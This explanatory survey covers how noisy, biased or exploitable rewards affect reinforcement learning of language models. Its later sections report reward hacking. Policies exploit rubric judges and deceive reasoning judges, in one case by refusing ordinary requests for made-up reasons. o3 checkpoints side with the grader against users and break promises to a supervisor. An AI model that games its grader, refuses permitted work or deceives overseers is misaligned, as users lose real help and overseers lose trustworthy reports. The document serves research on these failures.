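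In one of these cases, the question was whether doctors may override a child's refusal to donate bone marrow to her mother. The rubric required a clear statement that they should not, but the policy answered that they could. GPT-4o-mini rated the answer 4.99 and DeepSeek rated it 1.96. Averaging the two scores would have given the answer a middling reward. Dropping the answer avoids that, but it also discards DeepSeek's correct low score, so training does nothing to discourage the answer.

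## How much random reward error training tolerates

Combining judges reduces reward errors but does not remove them, so developers need to know how many errors training can tolerate. Published results conflict. In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026) reversed the rewards for one prompt in five on a coding task and saw almost no loss in performance. In *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Zhu and Kang (2026) trained on wrong answer keys. Mathematics scores fell by 8 to 10 points, and no algorithm they tried repaired the damage. Both teams used tasks with checkable answers, so they could start from a nearly exact reward and add a known amount of error.

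### How errors shrink the gap between right and wrong

Suppose a verifier accepts a wrong answer with probability FP and rejects a right one with probability FN, whatever else the answer contains. A right answer then earns 1 − FN on average, and a wrong one earns FP. The gap between them is

J = (1 − FN) − FP = 1 − FP − FN

With an exact verifier the gap is 1, so errors multiply it by J, which statisticians call Youden's index. J is 0 for a verifier that decides by coin toss or accepts every answer, and negative for one that accepts wrong answers more often than right ones.

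An answer's average reward is FP + J·c, where c is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Every answer gets the FP term, so GRPO removes it by subtracting the group's average, leaving J times the signal from an exact verifier.

Take a hard prompt on which 5% of the policy's answers are right, and a verifier with both error rates at 10%. For 1,000 answers, the results are:

| | Answers | Rewarded | Average reward | Distance from the overall average | Same distance with an exact verifier |
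|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 50 | 45 | 0.90 | +0.76 | +0.95 |
| Wrong | 950 | 95 | 0.10 | −0.04 | −0.05 |

About two thirds of the 140 rewarded answers are wrong, but because J is 0.8, the average update still makes right answers more probable. The verifier accepts 95 wrong answers and rejects 855. Because its errors are random, the 95 share no feature that the policy could learn to repeat.

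Individual updates vary a lot around the average, though. Only 34% of groups of eight answers to this prompt contain a right one. An exact verifier produces no update from the other groups, while this verifier often accepts a wrong answer or two and produces an update anyway. About 54% of its updates come from groups with no right answer, and these cancel out over many steps without contributing anything.

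Dividing by the standard deviation weakens the signal further on hard prompts, because false positives make the rewards vary more. In groups of eight, the gap between the average advantages of right and wrong answers falls from 2.47 to 1.78, which is 72% of its original size instead of 80%. The figure stays at 80% on a prompt that the policy solves half the time, so the same verifier slows learning most on prompts that the policy rarely solves.

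### Learning, drift and collapse

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, worked out what J implies over a whole training run. In the simplest version of their model, each answer to a prompt is either good or bad, and p is the probability of a bad one. If the steps are small, p changes on average at the rate

dp/dt = −η (J/σ) [p(1 − p)]²

where η is the learning rate and σ is the standard deviation of the rewards. Nothing on the right except J can change sign, so J sets the direction. If J is positive, bad answers die out. If it is zero, the policy drifts without improving, and if it is negative, bad answers take over. A smaller positive J only makes learning slower, which Rad and colleagues summarize as "rate, not fate".

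They tested this by training Qwen2.5-3B with GRPO on 10,239 Python problems. They checked each program with unit tests, then randomly changed the verdict on each answer at chosen rates. Each setting had five runs of 1,410 steps. The table shows the share of 594 other problems that the policy solved at the first attempt:

| J | False-positive rate | False-negative rate | Solved |
|---|---|---|---|
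| Untrained model | – | – | 12.8% |
| 1.0 | 0% | 0% | 20.8% |
| 0.7 | 20% | 10% | 18.6% |
| 0.3 | 0% | 70% | 16.0% |
| 0.3 | 70% | 0% | 14.6% |
| 0.0 | 50% | 50% | 13.4% |
| −0.1 | 60% | 50% | 0.2% |

The change is in the predicted direction in every row. At −0.1, the policy lost nearly all its ability, even though the verifier was only slightly worse than random guessing. Rad and colleagues suspect that some of this loss came from answers that grew too long and got cut off, which added false negatives.

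The prediction that noise leaves the final result unchanged has weaker support. All the noisy runs were still behind the run with exact rewards when training stopped, and Rad and colleagues leave open where the noisy runs would have ended up with more training. *Quantifying Empirical Compute-Supervision Tradeoffs in RLVR* tested the prediction with two smaller Qwen2.5 models on grade-school mathematics, and the accuracy gap persisted despite large increases in computation. But the extra computation was used to sample more answers per prompt, while the theory concerns more training steps.

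The prediction fails even in theory once training includes the usual penalty for drifting from an earlier copy of the policy. Rad and colleagues show that the penalty and the reward then balance at an accuracy that depends on J. This may help explain the large losses that El Mansouri, Seddik and Lahlou (2025) report in *Noise-corrected GRPO*. Gupta and Joshi put these losses at 0.2 to 30.7 points, depending on the model. The runs used random flips, a drift penalty and a fixed training length, but left out GRPO's limit on the size of each update. Restoring that limit recovered about 6 points in a short test, so the setup may have caused some of the loss.

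#### Whether false positives do more harm

The two rows with a J of 0.3 suggest that false positives harm training more than false negatives do. A verifier that makes only false negatives never rewards a wrong answer, but when the policy is right 12.8% of the time, a verifier that accepts 70% of wrong answers gives most of its rewards to them. In groups of eight at that success rate, the average advantage gap between right and wrong answers is 0.75 with only false negatives and 0.60 with only false positives, so GRPO's division by the standard deviation explains at least part of the difference between the two rows.

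This is one comparison on one model, with a difference of 1.4 points. Plesner and colleagues also varied the two rates separately, but their design can't show which kind of error does more harm. They made two random decisions for each group, one for each kind of error, and swapping the two rates leaves the distribution of advantages unchanged. Which error does more harm probably also changes during training. Rad and colleagues' equation implies that once nearly all answers are right, learning finishes faster without false negatives.

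### Errors that affect a whole group

J takes no account of how errors fall within a group. Plesner and colleagues tested this on short Python problems with three unit tests each, where the reward is the share of tests that a program passes. They trained on 374 problems with 16 answers per prompt and used 90 others for validation. The table shows the best validation reward when they flipped 10% of the results in four different ways:

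| What they flipped together | Qwen3-8B | GLM4-9B |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.900 | 0.905 |
| All results for a prompt | 0.891 | 0.900 |
| One test, for all answers to a prompt | 0.893 | 0.891 |
| All tests of one answer | 0.864 | 0.866 |
| Single test results | 0.854 | 0.875 |

Flips that affected every answer in the group lowered performance by at most 1.4 points, while flips of single answers or single results lowered it by 3.0 to 4.6 points. The average reward gap shrinks by the same factor of 0.8 in all four cases. Several of these settings had only one or two runs, but the pattern was the same for both models.

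Flipping all the rewards for a prompt reverses the sign of every advantage. If four answers have rewards of 1, 0, 0, 0, flipping them to 0, 1, 1, 1 changes the advantages from +1.73, −0.58, −0.58, −0.58 to −1.73, +0.58, +0.58, +0.58. If all of a prompt's rewards are flipped together with probability p, the average advantages are 1 − 2p times the correct ones. At 20%, training takes an average of two steps in the wrong direction for every eight in the right one.

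Flipping answers individually also creates reward differences between answers that should score the same. Suppose all 16 answers to a prompt are correct. If the verifier flips the whole group, every reward is 0 and the group produces no update. If it flips each answer with a probability of 10%, 81% of such groups produce an update. When it flips just one, that correct answer gets an advantage of −3.87. All-correct groups become more common as the policy improves, which probably explains part of the extra loss.

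In longer tests of whole-group flips, Qwen3-8B's late validation reward stayed within 1 point of the clean result at flip rates up to 20%, and was 2.0 points lower at 30%. At 40%, its best reward was 8.3 points lower than the clean result. These averages are uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval at 20% that runs from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8.

The experiment also tested a kind of error that is easier to tolerate, because Plesner and colleagues drew new errors each time a prompt came up. There were so few problems that each came up about 33 times. At an error rate of 20%, a typical problem would have had reversed rewards about 7 times and correct ones about 26 times, whereas a wrong answer key would have given the same wrong reward every time.

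### The same noise with different models

Lv, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *The Climb Carves Wisdom Deeper Than the Summit*, had earlier trained models on 57,000 math problems and flipped the rewards for every answer to some of them. They used four answers per prompt and proximal policy optimization instead of GRPO. Qwen2.5-7B started at about 5% on MATH-500 and peaked at 75.9% with correct rewards. It reached 72.0% with rewards flipped on 40% of questions, but training collapsed at 50%.

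They chose to flip whole questions because they expected that flipping single answers would only slow training. Plesner and colleagues found the reverse. The difference may come from the algorithm, since proximal policy optimization does not compare answers within a group.

Llama-3.1-8B was much less tolerant. Its accuracy on MATH-500 fell to zero when Lv and colleagues flipped the rewards for 30% of questions, although J was still 0.4. They attribute this to Llama's weaker reasoning and give evidence that Qwen had less to learn. In another run, they rewarded Qwen only for using phrases from a list of 40, such as "we know that" and "first I need to", whether or not its answers were correct. Its accuracy peaked at 70.2%, then declined as its reasoning grew so long that it ran out of space before giving an answer.

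If rewarding stock phrases can raise a score from 5% to 70%, the model must already have been able to solve most of these problems, and training mainly had to bring out a way of answering it already had. A very noisy reward may be enough for that but not for teaching a model something new, so Qwen's result is weak evidence about how much noise training tolerates when a model has more to learn.

### Wrong labels that follow the model's own mistakes

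Zhu and Kang studied errors in the answer key, starting with a dataset that Shao, Li and colleagues had built for *Spurious Rewards* (2025). Every label in it was supposed to be a wrong answer from Qwen2.5-Math-7B, yet training on it had produced surprisingly good results. Zhu and Kang inspected 20 labels and found that 8 were correct, either because the problem had several valid answers or because the checker had failed to recognize an equivalent form of the correct answer. They used GPT-5 Pro, a checking program and a judge to remove such cases, which made up 16.4% of the data, leaving 12,769 problems with wrong labels.

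They then trained the same Qwen model with GRPO. Compared with correct labels, the wrong ones lowered accuracy by 9.0 points on MATH-500, 10.0 on the AIME competition problems and 8.5 on the easier AMC problems. The resulting policy did no better than one rewarded only for putting an answer in a box. When given several attempts at each problem, it scored up to 6.1% lower than the untrained model given the same number. Averaged over the benchmarks, the loss grew from 1.5 points with 10% wrong labels to 9.8 points with 100%.

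The wrong labels were harmful because they came from the policy's own mistakes, so it could easily match them. It earned 149% more reward on them than on correct labels, and training made those mistakes more likely. *Can LLMs Learn to Reason Robustly under Noisy Supervision?* (2026) states more generally that a label influences training only if the policy can produce answers that match it. If no answer matches a wrong label, every reward is zero and GRPO skips the prompt.

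Mislabelling half the questions is different from flipping half the rewards. Suppose 30% of wrong answers to the mislabelled questions match the label. The verifier rejects right answers on half of all questions, so the false-negative rate is 50%. It accepts 30% of wrong answers on the same half, so the false-positive rate is 15%. J is then 0.35, while flipping half the rewards gives a J of 0.

The two sides' findings are therefore closer than their papers' titles suggest. With half the labels wrong, the algorithms that Zhu and Kang tried ended 3.1 to 7.3 points below training on clean data. Lv and colleagues called their model robust after it lost 3.8 points with rewards flipped on 40% of questions. The two sides disagree partly about whether to compare a model trained on noisy rewards with the untrained model or with one trained on clean data.

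Human errors were harmful too. Zhu and Kang corrected 372 of 600 examples from BIRD, a collection of questions paired with database queries. They trained five models, with 32 to 685 billion parameters, on the original and corrected versions. Accuracy was 5.7% to 12.1% lower with the original version. Training made ten passes through only 600 examples, so the same wrong queries were used repeatedly.

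#### Structure and rate

In their October 2026 survey, Gupta and Joshi argue that both sides are right about different kinds of error. Their main claim is that the structure of errors matters more than their rate. Random errors mostly slow learning, wrong labels that follow the model's mistakes steadily lower accuracy, and errors that the policy can learn to trigger may stop or reverse its progress.

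Plesner and colleagues' results support the thesis even for random errors. For Qwen3-8B, a 10% error rate lowered the score by anywhere from under 1 point to 4.6 points, depending on how the flips were distributed, while raising the rate of whole-group flips from 10% to 30% lowered it by only one or two more points. But the rate still matters within each kind of error, as the sharp drop at 40% shows. Of the 46 surveyed studies that trained a policy, 44 used a Qwen model, so Llama's collapse at 30% may be less unusual than it looks.

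### Correcting for known error rates

If developers know the two error rates, they can adjust the rewards so that the errors cancel out on average. An answer's average reward is FP + J·c, so the adjusted reward is

r′ = (r − FP) / J

If a verifier rejects 10% of right answers and accepts 10% of wrong ones, the adjustment changes a reward of 1 to 1.125 and a reward of 0 to −0.125. Right answers then average 0.9 × 1.125 − 0.1 × 0.125 = 1, and wrong ones average 0.1 × 1.125 − 0.9 × 0.125 = 0, as with an exact verifier. If both error rates are 45%, the adjusted rewards are 5.5 and −4.5. These are still correct on average, but they vary so much that training needs many more answers to benefit.

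GRPO would undo this adjustment because its advantages depend only on the relative distances between rewards. Developers therefore have to apply a correction after GRPO calculates the advantages. If the error rates are the same for all prompts, dividing the advantages by J only makes every update larger, much like raising the learning rate. A correction can do more than scale the updates when the rates differ between prompts or kinds of answer, but then developers need to know each rate.

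*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2025) presents a correction of this type, which needs both error rates, and another that needs only the false-negative rate. According to Gupta and Joshi, developers can estimate the false-negative rate during training by sending about 10% of a rule's rejections to a small verifier model. When the rule rejected right answers because of their format, the second correction raised accuracy from 20.4% to 31.2%. With real verifiers, the gains over a rule were 1.2 to 2.8 points. El Mansouri and colleagues estimated both rates from a set of labelled answers and gained up to 6.7 points in mathematics and 1.5 in coding with reward models.

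Both methods assume that the verifier's errors depend only on whether the answer is right. When Zhu and Kang made half the labels wrong and gave Cai and colleagues' second method the true error rates, it did not consistently beat ordinary GRPO. On the uncorrected database questions, models trained with it performed 5.1% to 16.3% worse than those trained on clean data. An overall error rate doesn't show which labels are wrong, so the method treats correct and incorrect labels alike. Four other changes to GRPO meant to stabilize training did not consistently help either.

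### When random rewards seem to help

According to Gupta and Joshi, Shao and colleagues raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's MATH-500 score by 21.4 points by training it on random rewards, even though a reward that ignores the answer has a J of 0 and should not improve the model. Correct rewards raised the score by 29.1 points. Llama and OLMo models gained little from random rewards or got worse. Qwen's gains largely disappeared on AIME 2025, a competition held after the model's release.

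Researchers have offered three explanations for why random rewards can improve Qwen's performance. Shao and colleagues attribute the gains to the limit on the size of each training update. Random rewards favor no behavior on average, but the limit reduces some updates more than others, and the resulting imbalance may strengthen Qwen's existing habit of reasoning in the style of computer code. A second group suspects that the test problems were in the model's original training data. Given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced the rest for 54.6% of them, compared with 3.8% for Llama-3.1-8B. On a new benchmark, only correct rewards gave stable gains. A third group calculates that the effect of the limit is too small to matter and attributes the gains to the strength of the model, since some other models also improved. *Mirage or Method?* (2025) similarly concludes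 that how well a model withstands noisy rewards depends on how well its abilities match the task, not only on whether the test problems were in its training data.

The question is still open, but it affects how to read the other experiments. A high score after noisy training shows tolerance only if a random reward would have produced a much lower one. Rad and colleagues tested a random reward as a control, and it added just 0.6 points, so the gains in their other runs probably came from the verifier. In Plesner and colleagues' experiment, training with whole-group flips at 50% still raised the best reward from 0.487 to 0.599, but they had left a penalty for missing code blocks unflipped, so the policy could still learn to format its answers. Lv and colleagues' policy collapsed at 50%, but their results with a phrase reward show how much a Qwen model can gain on MATH-500 without any check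 of its answers.

Random labels differ from random rewards because a random answer key almost never rewards a right answer, while a coin toss is equally likely to reward right and wrong answers. When Zhu and Kang used random whole numbers as the answer key, accuracy fell 6.7 to 27.8 points below the untrained model's.

### From right-or-wrong rewards to graded ones

Nearly all this evidence comes from mathematics and code, where answers are either right or wrong and the true rewards for a right and a wrong answer always differ by 1. Two essays may differ in quality by only 0.05. J has no exact equivalent for such scores, and the closest measure is the judge's signal-to-noise ratio. This ratio falls as the policy's answers become more alike, so training may tolerate less noise later in a run.

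Plesner and colleagues' experiment with unit tests is the closest of these to grading with a rubric, since each test works like a criterion and the reward is the share of tests passed. Random errors on single tests were among the most harmful kinds of error they tried. A rubric with more than three criteria might average out more of this noise.

Lv and colleagues ran the most direct test on open-ended requests. They trained three reward models that picked the more helpful of two responses 85%, 75% and 65% of the time, then used each to train Qwen2.5-7B. GPT-4o compared the resulting policies on 200 requests, and three human evaluators reached similar conclusions. The win rate of the policy trained with the 85% model was only 4 percentage points above its loss rate against the policy from the 75% model, but 25 points above it against the policy from the 65% model. Training therefore tolerated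 some reward error on these requests, but less than in mathematics, where Qwen2.5-7B did well even with rewards flipped on 40% of questions. The weakest reward model also gave most responses scores near 0.5, so its errors may not be the only reason its policy did worse.

Real verifiers also harm training more than one would expect from J. Gupta and Joshi cite experiments in which judges that were at most 81% accurate made a policy worse than it was before training, while judges that were at least 92% accurate improved it. If an 81% accurate judge made random errors at equal rates on right and wrong answers, J would be 0.62 and the policy should have learned. In Plesner and colleagues' experiment, replacing the unit tests with a 4-billion-parameter judge lowered the best reward from 0.900 to 0.704, although the judge recognized over 90% of correct results. The judge's scores kept rising while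 the policy's real performance fell, which random errors would not explain.

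## When models learn to satisfy the judge instead of the task

The failure of Plesner and colleagues' small judge is typical of exploitable errors, which become more common as training rewards them.

Suppose a checker makes no mistakes except that it accepts any answer containing one stock phrase, which appears in 1% of wrong answers, so its false-positive rate is 1%. If one answer in a group of eight wrong answers contains the phrase, that answer gets an advantage of +2.65, and training makes the phrase more likely. Random errors would give the same advantage to unrelated wrong answers in different groups. As the phrase becomes more common, the false-positive rate can climb from 1% to nearly 100%, and J, the gap in average reward between right and wrong answers, can fall from 0.99 to almost zero.

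### Exploitable errors in a controlled test

Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, compared the two kinds of error on sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756, for which a program can always compute the right answer. They built a chosen fault into the checker, trained two small models for 500 steps with a variant of GRPO, and tested them on 500 new sums:

| Fault in the checker | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo3-7B |
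|---|---|---|
| None | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| Accepts a random half of wrong answers | 82.2% | 87.4% |
| Rejects a random half of right answers | 84.1% | 80.0% |
| Rejects right answers in a common format | 85.2% | 93.0% |
| Accepts answers within 10% of the right one | 69.2% | 54.3% |
| Accepts any answer with a certain polite word | 64.3% | 54.3% |
| Accepts any answer with a certain programming word | 0.6% | 2.0% |

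Rejecting correct answers because of their format did almost no harm, because the policies learned to use another format. In an extreme version, the checker rejected every answer in English. Qwen learned to answer in Chinese and then improved at arithmetic.

Training stopped making progress early when the checker accepted near misses. By about step 50, it was accepting almost every wrong answer the model gave, so in most groups every answer got the same reward and the group produced no update. When Egashira and colleagues accepted near misses on only one side of the right answer, the models ended up worse, even though the checker made fewer mistakes at the start. A checker's error rate before training is therefore a poor guide to how much its errors will harm the model.

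The two trigger words had different effects because of what came with them. With the polite word, the policy added it and did the arithmetic much as before. With the programming word, it wrote code that it could not run and then gave an arbitrary number as the result. Egashira and colleagues measure this difference with a trigger's conditional advantage:

C(t) = (1/|S_t|) Σ A\*_i

S_t is the set of answers that contain trigger t, and A\*_i is the advantage that answer i would get from an exact checker. In a group with true rewards of 1, 1, 0, 0, the advantages are +1, +1, −1, −1. A trigger that appears in the first three answers has a conditional advantage of +0.33, and one that appears only in the last two has −1.

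They then trained about 60 more models, each with a different three-word phrase as the trigger. Four of them show the pattern:

| Answers with the phrase before training | Conditional advantage | True reward after training |
|---|---|---|
| 12.1% | +0.27 | 0.68 |
| 5.1% | +0.21 | 0.72 |
| 5.9% | −0.14 | 0.89 |
| 12.8% | −0.13 | 0.02 |

When a phrase tends to appear in right answers, it spreads with them, and progress stalls once most answers contain it. Phrases that tend to appear in wrong answers die out if they are rare at the start but take over if they are common.

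The programming word was also harmful only when it worked reliably. When it worked 80% of the time, Qwen's accuracy fell at first and then partly recovered. When it worked half the time, the policy did not exploit it and learned almost as well as with an exact checker. A likely reason is that wrong answers with the word then earned only 0.5 on average, so a policy that could learn to solve 85% of the sums earned more by solving them. Gupta and Joshi instead attribute the result to a low conditional advantage, but conditional advantage is calculated from true rewards, so it doesn't depend on how often the word works.

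The policy also has to produce the trigger. An instruction-tuned Qwen model never wrote the programming word during training, and it learned normally from the same faulty checker.

These faults were artificial, but Gupta and Joshi cite similar results with real judges. One judge model tended to accept outputs that contained only a generic opening, and 94% of a policy's outputs came to take that form. With another judge, five of ten training runs collapsed, mostly into empty answers. Real flaws don't always have this effect. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) studies programming tests that persistently accept some wrong programs. In the runs on leaky tests that Gupta and Joshi describe, the reward was inflated, but accuracy on new problems was unaffected and the policy did not learn to exploit the leaks further over 800 steps.

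### Weak and strong judges with the same rubrics

A rubric gives a policy many separate chances to earn undeserved credit. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (May 2026), Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues at Scale AI measured how often this happens. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with GRPO on about 12,500 medical prompts and, in separate runs, 19,800 science prompts, each with its own rubric.

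In each subject, one policy trained with a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, and another with a strong judge, gpt-oss-120b. A panel of three more capable models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) graded the policies' answers at regular intervals but did not affect training. Before training, the weak judge agreed with the panel's majority on 82.9% of medical criteria and 75.8% of science criteria, while the strong judge agreed on 92.1% in both subjects.

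Under the weak judge, the training reward rose sharply while the panel's scores rose much less and then levelled off. To see how much of the new reward was undeserved, Mahmoud and colleagues looked at criteria that the training judge marked as met at one checkpoint but not at the previous one, 25 steps earlier. They defined

exploitation rate = (weight of newly credited criteria that the panel rejects) / (weight of all newly credited criteria)

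The panel rejects a criterion only if all three members mark it as unmet. Suppose the judge newly credits criteria with weights of 5, 3 and 2, and the panel rejects those worth 3 and 2. The exploitation rate is 5/10, or 50%. The results were:

| Training judge | Medicine | Science |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | Rose from 39% to 65% | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 15–21%, no upward trend | 19–28%, no upward trend |

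By the end of the weak judge's medical run, almost two-thirds of the new credit went to criteria that all three panel members marked as unmet. The rate also rose by about 25 points for policies with 14 and 32 billion parameters. The same divergence appeared on HealthBench, which a different model graded. The policy trained with the weak judge peaked at 0.293 after 200 steps and fell to 0.277 by step 450, while the policy trained with the strong judge ended at 0.316.

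The rise in the exploitation rate is better evidence of exploitation than its level. The weak judge's rate was already 39% at the start, when the policy had had little time to learn to exploit the judge, so much of it must be ordinary error. The same may be true of the strong judge's 15% to 21%. On a separate set of medical answers, the strong judge agreed with human experts about as well as the panel's unanimous verdicts did (scores of 80.2 and 80.5 on a measure that weighs met and unmet criteria equally), so some of the criteria the panel rejected may have been met. Mahmoud and colleagues conclude that a stronger judge reduces exploitation without eliminating it, but disagreement between graders would also produce a steady rate.

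They used GPT-5.4 to explain each of 53,447 wrongly credited criteria and sorted the explanations into three kinds of failure. In 36.0% of cases, the judge accepted an answer that met only part of a criterion. For example, if a rubric for treating a burn required both cool running water and a warning against ice, an answer that mentioned only the water might get full credit. In 34.6%, the judge credited something the answer hadn't said. It might credit an answer for explaining when to see a doctor, for instance, when the answer said only that burns can be serious. In the other 29.4%, the judge accepted something related but less specific, such as advice to keep the burn clean when the criterion required a loose dressing.

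The weak judge made about seven times as many of these mistakes as the strong one, but the mix of mistakes was nearly the same for both and barely changed during training. The policy seems to have produced more and more answers that exposed the same weaknesses rather than new ones.

### When the rubric leaves something out

A judge can apply every criterion correctly and still reward a worse answer if the rubric is incomplete. Mahmoud and colleagues tested this on the medical policy trained with the strong judge. When the panel's models compared its answers with the untrained model's using the rubric, they preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of prompts. When they compared the answers without the rubric, they preferred the untrained model on 78.4%. They also rated several qualities on a seven-point scale:

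| Quality | Change after training |
|---|---|
| Completeness | +1.07 |
| Factual correctness | −0.85 |
| Relevance | −1.10 |
| Conciseness | −2.91 |
| Overall quality | −1.02 |

The same models graded with and without the rubric, so a weak judge cannot explain the reversal. Mahmoud and colleagues point to the rubrics' contents. Criteria that reward an answer for including something carried 90.2% of the weight, while criteria that check whether it is true or free of unwanted content carried 8.6%. A rubric writer can list the facts a good answer should contain, but not every false or irrelevant statement a bad one might add. After training, the policy met 42.5% of the criteria for including something, up from 27.6%, but its score on the criteria for truth and unwanted content fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. Its answers also became 2.8 times as long and contained more incorrect claims.

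It is harder to say how much worse the answers became. Graders without the rubric were instructed to rate conciseness and relevance, among other qualities, and to count false claims. A long answer contains more false claims than a short one even if the same share is false, so these instructions favored the untrained model's shorter answers. No people compared the two sets of answers. The evidence is also correlational, since nobody retrained the policy with a more balanced rubric to see whether the problem went away.

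The result casts doubt on Gunjal and colleagues' earlier finding that removing pitfalls from their rubrics did not lower a policy's HealthBench score. By Mahmoud and colleagues' count, 76.1% of HealthBench's weight goes to criteria that reward including something, so the benchmark may not measure much of the harm that pitfalls are meant to prevent.

Replacing the weak judge with a stronger one roughly halved the fall in overall quality in medicine and reduced it from 1.65 points to 0.31 in science. But no judge can penalize padding if the rubric doesn't mention it.

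### How soon a policy finds a judge's bias

Real judges have many biases at once, which makes it hard to tell which of them a policy is exploiting, or since when. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, dealt with this by adding a known bias to an ordinary judge:

biased reward = ordinary judge's score + 0.5 · b

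Here b is 1 if a second judge finds a chosen feature in the answer and 0 otherwise. The feature was the use of certain words, a certain layout, a tone of blessing, or praise for the answer itself. The researchers trained the policy, Qwen3-4B, on the sum and also tracked the ordinary score. They defined the start of exploitation as the step when both the gap between the two scores and the share of high-scoring answers with the feature had passed set thresholds.

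They tried all four biases on instruction-following prompts and on HealthBench. The policy exploited the bias in six of the eight combinations, starting between steps 68 and 478. It never did so in the other two, perhaps because answers to those prompts rarely had the feature.

The timing depended on whether the feature tended to appear in good answers. Wang and colleagues measured this over the first 60 steps with an odds ratio, which is above 1 if the feature is more common in good answers than in poor ones. If 20% of good answers and 10% of poor ones have it, the odds ratio is (0.20/0.80) / (0.10/0.90) = 2.25. The six exploited biases compare as follows:

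| Odds ratio | Prompts | Exploitation began at step |
|---|---|---|
| 1.09 | Instruction following | 116 |
| 1.02 | HealthBench | 68 |
| 0.91 | HealthBench | 91 |
| 0.86 | Instruction following | 301 |
| 0.57 | HealthBench | 460 |
| 0.53 | Instruction following | 478 |

This fits Egashira and colleagues' finding that a trigger spreads more easily when it accompanies correct answers. But there are only six cases, and in the earliest ones the feature may already have been spreading by step 60, which would itself affect the odds ratio.

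After discovery, the share of answers with the exploited feature usually rose by at least 40% within 100 steps. The layout bias was the exception. Qwen3-4B produced that layout only 66% of the time even when directly asked to, compared with 95% or more for the other features.

Exploitation also harmed the skill that training was meant to improve. Ordinary rubric training raised the HealthBench score from 42.8 to 47.4, while training with a bonus for self-praise lowered it to 36.1. ArenaHard scores did not reliably reflect the damage. Among the models trained on instruction-following prompts, the one that learned to praise itself scored 10.5 on ArenaHard, while the one trained without a bias scored 8.5.

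### Judges that reason, and policies that deceive them

A judge that reasons before giving a score is usually more accurate, so it might also be harder to exploit. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) at Meta and Yale tested this in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*. They treated gpt-oss-120b as the standard of quality and trained smaller Qwen3 models to reproduce its 0-to-9 scores. Some of these judges gave a score immediately, while others also learned to imitate gpt-oss-120b's reasoning. The researchers then used the small judges to train three policies on general requests for up to 1,200 steps, and graded the results with gpt-oss-120b.

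Every judge that scored without reasoning led to reward hacking, from the smallest (1.7 billion parameters) to the largest (14 billion). Most of the policies eventually received the top score from their training judge while the scores gpt-oss-120b gave them fell. Larger judges only delayed this. Giving the largest judge rubrics written by gpt-oss-120b raised its agreement with that model from 87.8 to 89.7 on a scale where 100 is perfect, but policies still exploited it. A penalty for drifting from the starting model did not prevent the hacking either.

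The scores that gpt-oss-120b gave to policies trained with reasoning judges kept rising, slowly at first and then much faster after 700 to 1,000 steps. Liu and colleagues then read 100 answers from one of these policies, trained from Llama-3.1-8B, and found the same deception throughout. The policy refused ordinary requests for made-up reasons and added text that presented the refusal as correct. For example, when asked for an essay on the habits of successful people, it didn't write one. gpt-oss-120b still gave such answers high scores after they rewrote its instructions to target the pattern.

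The deception also worked on a model not used in training. In the creative writing section of the Arena-Hard-V2 benchmark, GPT-4.1 preferred this policy's answers to Gemini 2.0 Flash's about 90% of the time, which ranked the 8-billion-parameter policy above Gemini 2.5 and o4-mini. A policy trained with a judge that compared pairs of answers learned a similar deception and scored 90.8% in creative writing and 86.2% on the benchmark's hard prompts.

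The training judges had probably copied gpt-oss-120b's weaknesses along with its reasoning. Liu and colleagues also trained reasoning judges on its scores alone. The smaller of these agreed with gpt-oss-120b almost as well as the judge that imitated its reasoning (85.1 compared with 85.9), but the resulting policies fooled only the training judge. A judge's agreement with a stronger model is therefore a poor guide to whether a policy can fool both.

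Scale AI's panel and similar reference judges can therefore detect hacking in other experiments only when the policy's tricks don't also work on them. Using models from several companies makes a shared weakness less likely, but the same policy exploited both GPT-4.1 and gpt-oss-120b, even though their instructions and scoring methods differed. Reading a few of the policy's answers would have revealed the problem immediately.

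### Models that side with their grader

The policies in these experiments could have learned their tricks by trial and error, without representing the judge. A model that has information about how developers grade it might instead work out what the grader rewards and do that. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, July 2026) calls this reward-seeking and defines it as how much a model's behavior depends on its beliefs about what the grader rewards. The paper is a collaboration between OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behavior.

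Reward-seeking is hard to observe because a model that follows its grader and a model that follows its developers behave identically whenever the grader rewards what the developers want. Højmark and colleagues therefore made the two conflict. They trained two copies of a model on thousands of invented memos, articles and other documents. In one copy's documents, the grader prefers one of two equally good coding styles and users prefer the other. In the other copy's documents, the preferences are reversed. They then gave both copies ordinary coding tasks and calculated

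gap = R(grader prefers f, users prefer the alternative) − R(grader prefers the alternative, users prefer f)

Here R is the share of answers written in style f. If the first copy uses f in 70% of its answers and the second in 40%, the gap is 30 percentage points in the grader's favor. The documents name both preferences because, if they described only the grader's, a model might adopt that style after inferring that users wanted it too.

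They applied the method to four checkpoints from the reinforcement learning of OpenAI's o3, in a capabilities-focused run with no safety training. On average across 14 coding tests, the models increasingly sided with the grader against users, OpenAI's leadership and, as a control, European law. Their choices changed much less in conflicts that did not involve the grader. The increase was clear on two of the four main tests, but results were mixed on the other two.

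Another test involved honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, and could complete its task only by breaking the promise. The documents described either a grader that rewards finishing the task and leaders who want honesty, or the reverse:

| Checkpoint | Broke the promise when the grader rewards finishing the task | Broke the promise when the grader rewards honesty |
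|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The late checkpoint's honesty depended far more on what it had learned about the grader from the documents. Results were similar on a task that tempted the model to falsify a report. Højmark and colleagues also found that training gpt-oss-120b to cheat on tests raised its average gap in the grader's favor from 33 to 86 percentage points. In the same comparison for Kimi K2.5, another open model, the gap rose only from 2 to 15 points.

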